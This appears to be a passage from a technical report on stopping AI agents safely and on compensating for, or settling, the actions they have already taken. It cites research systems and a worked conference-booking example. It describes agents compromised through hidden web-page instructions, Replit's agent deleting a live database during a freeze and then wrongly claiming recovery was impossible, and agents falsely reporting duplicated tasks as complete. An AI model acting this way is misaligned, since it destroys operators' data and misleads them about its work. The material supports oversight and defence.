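| Work | What has happened | What is pending | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
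| Venue hold, deposit, customer records and emails | All complete | Nothing | Each request and its confirmation |
| Catering order | The harness has sent it | The caterer's reply | The request only |
| Hotel rooms | The harness has queued the job | The booking | The identifiers of the job and the run |

If the operator kills the harness, the log stays as it is in the table. The caterer's reply arrives too late for the harness to record it. The hotel job stays in its queue. If a supervisor program restarts the harness from notes saved before the catering order, the agent might place a second $2,500 order.

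If the operator cancels with a 20-second limit, the harness records the stop, refuses new actions and keeps waiting for the caterer's reply. Meanwhile, it can remove the hotel job, which does not depend on the catering. If the caterer confirms after six seconds, the harness logs the confirmation, saves its notes and exits. If the caterer has not replied after, say, 15 seconds, the harness should stop waiting and mark the order as unconfirmed, so that it has five seconds left to finish cleaning up.

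Cancellation has therefore removed the hotel job and may have established what happened to the catering order. It has not changed the deposit, the customer records or the emails, unless the developer included compensation for them in the clean-up.

After either procedure, the saved notes affect what happens when the agent is restarted. In Eino, a developer can have the harness save a checkpoint when it stops. According to CloudWeGo, the next start with the same checkpoint identifier automatically resumes the interrupted run. This is convenient for planned maintenance, but a routine restart of the service could also resume the conference agent when the operator wants it to stay stopped. Eino's option to stop without saving a checkpoint avoids this. Restarting without saved progress risks repeating actions, however. Restate can restart a completed run as a new one, but it keeps no partial progress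 and repeats every operation, which here would include paying the deposit.

### Choosing between the two procedures

The choice depends on how much harm the agent will do during the grace period, the time that the operator allows for an orderly stop, and how much loss the clean-up will prevent. The following rule is an illustration and not an industry standard. Cancel gracefully when

h × g < L

where h is the expected harm per second while the run is stopping, g is the grace period in seconds, and L is the loss that clean-up avoids.

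Suppose the grace period is 20 seconds and an orderly stop would avoid $4,000 of loss. If the agent is doing $50 of harm a second, the grace period costs $1,000, so the operator should cancel gracefully. At $1,000 a second, the grace period costs $20,000, so the operator should terminate immediately. The two procedures cost the same at $200 a second.

By the same formula, the longest grace period worth allowing is L divided by h. That is 80 seconds at $50 a second and four seconds at $1,000 a second. Even at the higher rate, a grace period could be worthwhile if the harness could clean up within four seconds.

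If the harness refuses new actions as soon as the stop arrives, h includes only the harm from the current action and from work already running elsewhere, which may be far less than the harm the agent was doing before. If the clean-up might fail, the operator should multiply L by the chance that it succeeds. With a 50% chance, the expected saving in the example falls to $2,000 and the break-even point to $100 a second. L should also exclude any loss that somebody could still make good after a termination.

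An average can also hide the worst case. An agent with a small chance of deleting a customer database may have a modest expected harm per second, but the operator may reasonably refuse to take that chance. No one will have time to estimate these figures during an emergency, when the operator's reaction time adds to the harm, so the organisation should work them out beforehand for each type of agent and set the default stop accordingly.

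### Lac-Mégantic

The rule can fail badly because harm does not always end when the agent stops. On the night of 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. The train was carrying about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014), he applied hand brakes to seven vehicles at the front and left one locomotive running, which kept the air brakes supplied with air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters put out the fire by shutting the locomotive down, in line with the railway's instructions. But the air then slowly leaked out of the brakes. At about one in the morning, the train rolled away and derailed in the centre of the town. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

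The hand brakes alone were too weak to hold the train, so its safety depended on the engine, which the firefighters had to turn off. Perez uses the disaster to argue that the rules for stopping a system must also cover the state it is left in. The Canadian regulator responded to the disaster with rules on how railways must secure parked trains, including a ban on leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was attached to loaded tank cars carrying dangerous goods.

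Killing an agent partway through a task can leave a temporary change in place. Suppose an agent switches off a database's backups while it reorganises the records, planning to switch them on again at the end. If the operator kills it halfway, the backups stay off, and the organisation may not notice until it needs one. Before deployment, developers should list whatever depends on the agent continuing to run. They can then give each item a default that takes effect without the agent, such as a timer on the database that turns the backups on again.

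### Why a compromised agent should get no grace period

An agent is compromised if an attacker controls what it does, perhaps through instructions hidden in a web page or by altering the harness. The operator should then terminate it immediately. The attacker decides how to use the grace period, so the operator can't estimate h from the agent's past behaviour. A few seconds can be enough to do damage, as when the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds with no attacker involved.

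The clean-up may also be worthless. If the attacker has altered the harness, its SIGTERM handler could copy data out or delete the evidence. If the attacker controls only the model, the harness's fixed clean-up code may still be sound, but any clean-up the model directs is not. The saved notes may contain the attacker's instructions, which would compromise the agent again if it resumed from them. Investigators should keep the notes as evidence, but nobody should restart the agent from them.

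The operator should revoke the agent's credentials when killing the process, since the attacker may have copied them to another machine. If investigators want to examine the program's memory, the operator can suspend the program with the Linux signal SIGSTOP, which, like SIGKILL, no program can block. A suspended program executes no further instructions, so the attacker gets no grace period.

### Compensation after termination

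A terminated agent cannot clean up after itself, but somebody else can if they know what it did. They cannot rely on the agent's own list of actions. According to an essay on tianpan.co, a list kept in the model's working notes can be lost in a crash, and even a surviving list may be wrong because an outside system may have recorded something different. The essay recommends a durable log, which survives the end of the agent's process, with one entry for each tool call. Each entry holds the purpose of the call, the request and its identifier, the reply, the final status and the status of any compensating action.

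If the harness sends a payment before logging it, killing the harness between the two steps leaves no record of the payment in the log, so an investigator would not know to ask about it. If the harness logs the payment first, killing it between the two steps leaves an entry for a payment that may or may not have gone out, which the investigator can ask the payment company about.

Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter. The agent must also be unable to alter the log that people use afterwards. The harness can send log entries to a separate service that lets it add entries but not change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the harness could still add false entries, so the operator should check important entries against the bank's or supplier's records.

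Some compensation can run automatically even after a forced stop. Restate's *Graceful cancellations* explains that when an operator kills one part of a larger task, the part that called it still receives an error and can run its own compensation. This works only if the calling part is still running and its developer wrote code to handle the error.

If the operator has killed the conference agent, a colleague can open the log on the other computer and find the identifier and confirmation for the venue payment, which are enough to request the deposit back, less the $200 fee. The log records the catering order but no reply, so the colleague will have to ask the caterer whether there is anything to cancel.

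## How compensation reverses completed actions

Compensation reverses a stopped agent's completed actions one at a time. Database researchers developed the method in the 1980s.

### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If a program crashes halfway through one, the database rolls it back, restoring the old values. Until the transaction finishes, the database can lock the data involved so that other programs don't read or build on a half-finished result.

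A long database transaction can hold locks that delay the shorter, more common ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, so that other programs can do their work between them. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did.

Call the steps T1, T2 and so on, and their compensations C1, C2 and so on. If the operator abandons the saga after step k, the full history is

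T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If step k fails, the system starts by compensating for the step before it, assuming that the failed step changed nothing. That assumption is fairly safe inside one database, but much less safe when the step is a request to a supplier, who may have acted on it before the connection broke.

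A saga differs from a rollback in that each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can read and use the result before the compensation runs. Suppose the conference agent changes a customer's address at ten o'clock and a sales assistant posts a brochure to the new address at half past. When the operator restores the old address at eleven, the brochure is already in the post. A single transaction would have prevented this by locking the record, but the record would have stayed locked until the agent finished arranging the conference.

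Compensation can cost money, for example in cancellation fees, and it can fail if the supplier's website is down or the refund deadline has passed. The software that runs the compensation therefore has to keep track of which actions it has undone.

### The compensation log

The harness needs a log with one entry for each action. In outline, it works like this:

```
PERFORM(action, inputs)
    find the compensation for this action
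    if there is none, ask a person before going on
    log: action, inputs, compensation, old values, key, PENDING
    send the action with its key
    log: the reply, and DONE, FAILED or UNKNOWN

CANCEL(run)
    refuse new actions from the run
    for each log entry of the run, newest first:
        if FAILED or COMPENSATED, skip it
        if PENDING or UNKNOWN, or if it has no compensation,
            mark it UNRESOLVED
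        otherwise
            send the compensation with a key of its own
            on a temporary error, wait and retry, up to a limit
            mark the entry COMPENSATED or UNRESOLVED
    report every UNRESOLVED entry and every cost to the operator
```

The harness logs each action before sending it, so that there is still a record of it if the system crashes. It also has to log old values before the agent overwrites them, because they can't be read from the record afterwards. Other details exist only after the action, such as the confirmation reference in an airline's reply, which the harness needs to cancel a flight.

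An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. Suppose the harness asks for a refund and the connection times out. It can't tell whether the request arrived. If it sends the request again with the same key, a service that supports such keys detects the duplicate and pays only one refund. Without that support, the harness should look up the payment before trying again.

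The harness marks each log entry as it processes it, so if it crashes during the cancellation, a replacement can read the log and continue. One failed compensation should not stop the rest. The harness can still compensate any earlier step that doesn't depend on the one that failed.

### Compensating the conference agent's first three steps

The conference agent's log would hold the following for the venue hold, the deposit and the customer records.

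| Step | Logged before the action | Logged after the action | Compensation | What remains different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Venue hold | Venue and dates | Hold reference | Release the hold | The venue may have turned another customer away |
| 2. Deposit | Amount and refund terms | Payment reference | Request a refund | The organisation has lost $200 |
| 3. Customer records | Old value of each field | New value of each field | Write the old values back | Someone may have used the new values |

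The harness works through the actions in reverse order, starting by removing the hotel job from the queue. It cannot confirm the catering order or recall the emails, so it marks them as unresolved for a person to handle and moves on to the records.

To restore 120 records, the harness should compare each field with the value the agent wrote and put the old value back only where the two still match. Loading last night's backup of the database would also erase everything other people have changed since. If 117 records still match and a colleague has corrected the other three, the harness restores the 117 and lists the three for the operator. The comparison and the write have to be a single database operation, or the colleague could edit a record between them.

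The harness then asks the venue to refund the deposit, sending the payment reference and a new key with the request. It asks for $3,800, which is the $4,000 deposit less the $200 fee. The money may take days to arrive after the venue accepts the request, so the entry should stay open until the refund appears on the bank statement. The accounts will then show a payment of $4,000 and a refund of $3,800.

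The harness releases the venue hold last. If it released the hold first, the venue's system might close the booking, and the refund request would then have no booking to refer to.

The operator may not want to reverse every completed step. If a colleague is taking over the conference, the organisation still needs the venue and would lose $200 by cancelling the deposit. The order to stop and the order to compensate should therefore be separate commands, and the operator should be able to choose which steps to compensate.

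### Why the model should not keep the log

A crash or compaction can erase the history of a run from a language model's context, so developers can't rely on asking the model what it did and telling it to undo everything.

Models also make mistakes about events that are still in their context. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) tested four models on problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark of planning and scheduling tasks. In one problem, Pat drives to Boston airport to collect two wedding guests and arrives at 12:40. At 1:00, an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting out for the airport after 1:00, although he had already arrived. GPT-4o made similar errors. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but did not lengthen the affected journey. OpenAI's o1 produced a workable plan.

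In another problem, a flight is delayed on the day of a Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four rules in its instructions. It left the oven unattended, allowed only half an hour for the hour-long drive to the airport, cut the time for side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes and delayed dinner by half an hour.

A model that changes its account of past actions could try to cancel a booking it never made or overlook one it did make. Chang and Geng built SagaLLM to address this problem. It records each completed action in a permanent log outside the model and uses separate agents with very short contexts to check plans.

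The experiment is better evidence that the models forget than that SagaLLM can compensate. Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with the four models working alone, but they reported no success rates and printed schedules from the models but none from SagaLLM. The disruptions were a late flight and a traffic jam. No operator cancelled a run, and the tasks involved making plans, not carrying them out. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so current ones may forget less.

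### Who chooses the compensation

Few agent systems provide a way to undo completed actions. A 2026 survey of always-on agents found that 27 of the 435 works it covered, about 6%, exposed any rollback mechanism. Several research systems, including SagaLLM, have one, but they differ in who decides how to undo an action and when. Their developers designed and tested them mainly for recovery from failures. This differs from obeying a stop order because after a failure the system is usually still trying to finish the task.

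SagaLLM leaves most of the choice to a language model before the task begins. In its travel example, the model plans a trip to Berlin and Cologne, the user approves it, and the system turns the plan into five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the bookings that depend on it and replans that part of the trip.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that SagaLLM relies on the model to write the code that carries out the plan, to find the compensation for each tool, and to work out what inputs the compensation needs. A mistake in the compensation may stay hidden until somebody needs to use it.

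RAC sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. The developer can specify in the agent's settings which tool reverses another, for example that the tool for cancelling a flight reverses the tool for booking one. A tool's maker can put the same information in the tool's description, using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. RAC uses a model to identify the reversing tool only if neither the developer nor the tool's maker has specified it. When a tool fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC uses ordinary code to run the compensations from the log.

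Perera and colleagues compared RAC with three alternatives on two benchmarks: SagaLLM, a plain LangGraph agent, and the same LangGraph agent with recovery instructions in its prompt. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. SagaLLM's published code did not work for them, so they repaired it, and the results from their version may understate the original's performance.

The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Its tools were wrapped so that some calls failed. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecoms tasks. SagaLLM was within two percentage points of RAC in all three, while the plain agent scored 82%, 90% and 45%. But the benchmark also counts a task as a success if the agent hands it to a person and leaves no side effects. In the telecoms tasks, RAC completed 99% of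 the work and SagaLLM only 2%.

Every system succeeded in nearly every run on five REALM-Bench problems whose instructions described the possible failures. Perera and colleagues then added three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. In the group booking problem, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded for each system, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first and the stronger GPT-5.4 second.

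| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Group booking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The group booking is the closest of these to an operator's cancellation, because the agent can succeed only by undoing finished work. RAC succeeded twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but they do show that RAC does not reliably undo its completed actions.

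In most of these runs, RAC also had to get the compensation pairs from the model. A variant with pairs set by hand solved the same number of runs on every problem for which its results were reported. So the results support keeping a log and running compensations with ordinary code, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer chooses better pairs than a model does.

Compensation can itself become excessive. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the problem with permanent breakdowns, it replanned ten times, used five million tokens (the units of text that models process) and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In real use, each compensation would have been a request to a supplier's booking system. An operator should limit compensating actions too.

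RAC would need several changes before an operator could use it to cancel a run. A stop order should skip the retries and the search for alternatives, because both involve further action. After a rollback, RAC returns control to the agent, which might start booking again. Its published procedure also stops and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails, and it cannot yet compensate only part of a run.

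The most serious problem is that RAC assumes a tool has no side effects when it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, since an agent that raised an error whenever it printed a line of text would be useless. But RAC would make the same assumption about the conference agent's emails and skip them in the rollback. Developers should label harmless tools as harmless and have the harness query everything else.

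### Restoring recorded states

Another approach is to refuse any action that the system can't undo. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes matters worse.

The tools' developers decide in advance how to reverse each kind of command. The tools replace destructive commands with reversible ones. For example, deleting a file moves it to a backup volume. The undo agent goes through a stack of recorded changes, newest first, and restores each item's earlier state without making any choices. This works well on Kubernetes, a platform for running containers on many machines, because its users declare the state they want and the platform changes the machines to match. The agent can therefore undo a change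 by declaring the earlier state again.

STRATUS judges each repair by a severity score:

severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × violations + w3 × lost capacity

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive numbers. Violations are breaches of the agreed level of service, and lost capacity is the number of machines out of action. A repair may contain up to 20 commands. If the score afterwards is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses all of it. If undoing restores the earlier state, the score after each attempt can never exceed the score at the start.

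The guarantee does not hold partway through a repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. An operator who killed the agent at 18 would leave the service worse off than if nobody had tried to repair it. The operator should instead let the repair finish or have the undo agent reverse it.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud services with deliberate faults, such as a wrongly configured network port. With GPT-4o, it solved nine of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, or 69%, against 46% for the best of three other agents. In the ITBench benchmark, it solved nine of 18, or 50%, against 9% for that benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result overstates its ability, because in eight problems the injected fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected program, whereas real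 faults often survive a restart.

A further test on the 13 AIOpsLab problems measured how much undoing helps. STRATUS solved two problems with a single attempt, three when each retry started from whatever state the last attempt had left, and nine when an undo came before each retry. The difference is large, even for so few problems, and suggests that leftovers from a failed attempt get in the way of the next one. They would also get in the way of a person who takes over from a stopped agent.

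No operator interrupted a repair in these tests. The method also works only where restoring a recorded state is enough to undo a change, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensation. STRATUS could restore a server's settings, but it has no recorded state that would return a deposit from a venue's bank account.

### Delaying an action until it is final

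If the harness holds an action back, a stop order can discard it, and nobody has to compensate for it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that does this for some actions and compensates for others. The developer of each tool's adapter, the code that connects the tool to Atomix, puts its actions in one of three main classes:

- *Reversible* actions, such as a refundable reservation, go ahead at once. Atomix compensates for them if the task fails.
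- *Bufferable* actions, such as writing a local file, wait until the task is final.
- *Irreversible* actions, such as sending an email, also wait. The agent receives a message that the email is in a queue.

Atomix groups related actions into a transaction. Once all the calls in the group have returned, it closes the group to new actions, checks for conflicts with other agents, and then releases the actions it has held back. If the transaction fails before that point, Atomix discards the held actions and compensates for the completed reversible ones in reverse order.

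Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a fixed chance of failing, and the injected faults included errors before an action, lost replies after it, errors during compensation, duplicate requests and timeouts. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates or other residue. In a separate test, the agent tried to send 500 emails from transactions that later failed. The table gives the main results.

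| Method | Clean success, no faults | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the work | 60% | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Reserving provisionally, then confirming | 60% | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% | 500 |

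Atomix appears to do better with some faults than with none, probably because the column without faults covers only ten tasks, while each of the others covers 30. The gap between Atomix and restoring a saved state is within the margin of error. The other methods fall far behind at a 30% fault rate, but that rate was a stress test, and no ordinary service fails so often. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the rival versions themselves, so the table does not measure any commercial product.

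Lost replies seem to harm sagas most. When the researchers injected only that fault, at a rate of 10%, saga compensation succeeded in 43% of tasks and Atomix in 63%. With only duplicate requests, saga compensation succeeded in 70% and Atomix in 67%. The samples are small and the margins of error overlap, but the pattern makes sense because a saga may not compensate for an action if it never receives the reply.

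The email results are clearer. Saga compensation let 400 of the 500 emails through because a sent email cannot be reversed, whereas Atomix had not yet sent any. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails from transactions that succeeded. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, it let 300 through, so the protection depends on developers labelling actions correctly.

The emails came from transactions that ended for one of five reasons: a tool failure, a timeout, out-of-date information, a veto by a final check, or the choice of a rival plan. None was stopped by an operator, though the veto is fairly similar. Atomix should handle an operator's stop in the same way as long as its own process survives. If the operator kills that process, recovery depends on the saved log. The researchers checked only part of this recovery, with small software tests on one machine.

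There is little documentation of any of these methods being used in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, counts STRATUS's undo rule among the rollback mechanisms for agents. It finds that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and that only one study covers agent applications in production.

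### When other agents have used the results

Compensation gets harder when a second agent has acted on the first one's work. Suppose another agent in the organisation orders 120 name badges using the customer records that the conference agent changed. If the operator restores the records, the badges will carry the wrong details.

To deal with this, the log has to record which actions used which results. SagaLLM stores each dependency as a triple (first action, second action, condition), meaning that the second action depends on the first under that condition. RAC reconstructs a similar graph from its log and compensates for dependent actions before the ones they depend on. In this example, the operator would cancel the badges and then restore the records.

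Within one log, undoing actions from newest to oldest ensures that each action is undone before any action it relied on, because an action cannot use a result that does not exist yet. When several agents run on different machines, each with its own log and clock, the times in their logs may not be comparable. The agents then need a shared log, or each entry has to name the entries it relied on.

The operator should also pause the badge agent before changing anything, because the agent may otherwise read half-restored records and place another order. If the badges are still useful, the operator can keep the order and have the badge agent check the restored records before it continues. If the dependent agent belongs to another organisation, the operator can only tell its owner what has changed.

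STRATUS avoids most of these problems by letting only one agent make changes at a time. This is simple and safe, but the other agents have to wait, and the limit does not apply to engineers or outside software working on the same service.

Atomix lets agents work in parallel and checks for conflicts at the end. It numbers transactions in order. For each resource r, such as a customer record, it keeps a marker called a frontier, which rises to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. Transaction number e can become final only when

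frontier(r) ≥ e, for every resource r that it has read or changed

Atomix also records the version of every resource a transaction reads. If another agent has since changed one of those resources, the transaction fails and restarts with the new version.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents working on the same retail orders, some trying to cancel an order while others changed its address. In 100 runs without protection, the agents made an average of 4.97 conflicting changes per run. Locking an order during each call only reduced the average to 4.91, because the agents released the lock while they planned. Atomix prevented every conflict. Locking the order for the whole task did too, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds.

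These checks apply only to agents that make all their calls through Atomix. They also mean that a transaction that never finishes holds up every later one on the same record. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a hung agent can block others until a time limit expires. A killed agent could do the same, so the stop procedure should mark its open transactions as failed and compensate for them promptly.

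### Permission to compensate

If the operator has revoked the conference agent's payment key, the payment service will reject the agent's refund requests as well as its payments. Restoring the key would let the agent make payments again. The organisation therefore needs a separate compensation service with its own credentials, which the agent can't use.

Like the clean-up permission in a graceful cancellation, those credentials should be narrow. For the first three steps, the service only needs to request refunds, release holds and write old values to certain records. Many suppliers don't offer permissions that specific, and a single key may cover both payments and refunds. In that case, a proxy can hold the key, check each request against the log, and allow a refund only if the log contains a matching payment that hasn't been refunded yet.

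The organisation has to prepare for compensation before the agent starts. Some suppliers let only the account that made a booking cancel it. If the agent books a venue under its own account and an administrator then deletes that account, nobody may be able to cancel the booking online. It is safer to book under the organisation's account and give the agent limited access to it.

The operator first revokes the agent's access, then checks that none of its requests is still in progress, and only then activates the compensation service. If the agent were still acting during compensation, it might detect that the venue hold was gone and book the venue again. STRATUS likewise prevents its repair agent and its undo agent from making changes at the same time.

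The compensation service should run on ordinary code where possible. If the operator stopped the agent because the model was behaving badly, it makes little sense to let the same model choose the compensations. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which actions to undo. This might help with complicated repairs, but for a refund the log already contains everything the code needs. The service must also check who ordered the compensation, since an attacker could use it to cancel genuine bookings.

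The service's permissions should expire once the work is done. But the $3,800 may take several days to arrive, so whoever checks for it must still be able to read the bank statement after the service can no longer request refunds.

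## Actions that cannot be reversed or confirmed

Compensation leaves two of the conference agent's actions unresolved: the 120 emails and the catering order.

### Four kinds of action

An agent's completed actions fall into four kinds, depending on how much of the earlier situation anyone can bring back.

| Kind | When it applies | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly restorable | A full record of the earlier state exists, the operator can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or used the change | A wrong edit to a private file | Nothing |
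| Compensable at a cost | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a known price | A deposit that the venue refunds less $200 | The $200 |
| Repairable only by a further message or remedy | The action has reached other people, who need an explanation, an apology or a payment | An invitation with the wrong date | People have read it and may have acted on it |
| Irreversible | Nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for the change | Deleting the only copy of a file | The whole loss |

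Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes, including one for tools that change nothing, and sets strict conditions for exact restoration. For example, a setting isn't exactly restorable if only a supplier can change it back, even if a log holds the old value.

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts a mistaken notification as compensatable because a cancellation message can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi class any message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. A separate category for such messages is useful because a correction can limit the harm but cannot undo the fact that someone read the original. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats any action as irreversible if compensating for it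 would be prohibitively expensive.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 115 of the 203 tools that change anything (57%) as irreversible. These draft labels are not very reliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more pessimistic.

A tool's name may not indicate whether its action can be reversed. In browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

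### How an action changes kind

An action can become harder to reverse over time. A venue may refund a conference deposit until 30 days before the event and keep all of it after that. Some email systems let a sender withdraw a message from a colleague's inbox until the colleague reads it. After that, the sender can only send a correction.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores how reversible an agent's planned tool calls are and blocks those that score too low. It includes time limits in the score. If an action is reversible only within some bound, such as a deadline, the score is

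w while the bound holds, and 0 afterwards

where w is a weight attached to the description of the tool. If someone can compensate for the action at a loss, the score is

w × (1 − loss)

The deposit has a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.05, the share the venue keeps, so it scores 0.95. The score drops to 0 when the refund deadline passes.

The compensation log should therefore record the deadline for each compensation. When two actions don't depend on each other, the operator should start with the one whose deadline is sooner.

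### The Replit deletion

An operator also has to find out what can be recovered, and cannot rely on the agent's own answer. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

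In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him its rollback feature did not support databases. He was also told that rollback was impossible in this case because every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quoted, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which fits Lemkin's account if he started the rollback himself, as Vanlightly's *Remediation* also reports. The details of the recovery come mainly from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

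A language model can confidently answer questions about backups without using a tool to check them. If Lemkin had accepted the answer, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The opposite mistake is just as dangerous, because an operator who wrongly believes a backup exists may let an agent delete the original.

The operator should instead list the backups in the system that stores them, restore one to a separate location and compare it with what is missing. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent. The interface can help by showing what the log supports. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback screen that previews which steps it would restore and marks those it cannot compensate for automatically.

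### Unknown outcomes

An action has an unknown outcome if the harness has sent it but has no confirmation that it succeeded or failed. This often follows a timeout, which shows only that the harness stopped waiting. If a catering order times out, for example, the order may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the caterer may have accepted it but the reply was lost.

Repeating the order could result in two deliveries of food. Compensating actions can also go wrong. If the operator's cancellation reaches the caterer's system before the order does, the system finds nothing to cancel and then accepts the order when it arrives. A refund request for a payment that never happened might reverse an earlier payment to the same supplier.

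*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent completes an action on a simulated service but never receives the reply. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of 960 trials. Idempotency keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. With keys, those three services had no duplicates. The two models tested were small, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

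*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on six simulated services. In the simplest case, where the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models checked before repeating the action and caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, the same six models caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again.

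Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Imagine one case in which the request is lost and another in which it takes effect after a delay d. Until it does, every check gives the same answer in both. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must repeat the request within some time T, so it will do the same in the second. If the service's records lag by a time r, the agent is certain to cause a duplicate whenever

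d > T + r

Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. Suppose the caterer processes every order within two minutes and its order list is up to three minutes out of date. A check five minutes after sending the order is then conclusive. Few services publish such a limit, and without one, waiting is slow and unreliable. In Li's tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that allowed an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

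Idempotency keys prevent more duplicates when the receiving service supports them. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they repeated it. Logging the key before the first attempt, as the compensation log does, guards against both mistakes. The log should also record when the key expires, because the service may treat a repeat after that time as a new request.

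After a stop order, the operator should look up the catering order before resending it with the same idempotency key. If the first request never arrived, resending it will place an order the operator no longer wants.

### Settling an unknown outcome

The operator, or a recovery program acting for them, can work through an unknown outcome as follows:

1. Turn off automatic retries. In Li's tests, software that silently repeated failed requests cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.
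2. Look up the action in the receiving system, using the key or reference in the log.
3. If the system has no record of it, find out how long a request can take to appear, and check again after that.
4. Repeat the request only if the organisation still wants the action and the key is still valid.
5. Look for other evidence, such as a receipt, a bank entry or an answer from the supplier's staff.
6. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, leave the case open and give it to a person.

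In *Agent libOS*, an experimental system for running agents (Zhang, 2026), an action that was in progress during a crash keeps the status "unknown" after a restart. The system may check the provider's receipt if one is available. It does not treat a missing reply as proof of failure or send the request again, and it can flag the task as needing attention.

The agent's final report is also unreliable here. Li found that in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

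### Evidence-guided recovery

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reasons this way. The program keeps a list of every state of affairs that fits the evidence and removes those that each new observation rules out. It can query, wait, send or repeat a request, compensate, or hand the case to a person.

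The catering order may be lost, accepted or in transit. If an up-to-date order list doesn't show it, the program can rule out "accepted", but it still can't repeat the order because a copy may be in transit. If the order is still missing from the list after the caterer's processing limit has passed, it must have been lost.

The program blocks an action if it would add a violation, such as a duplicate, in any state still on the list, however unlikely that state is. A planner looks up to six decisions ahead and picks the permitted action most likely to lead to certified completion. The program certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and no request already accepted could make it false later.

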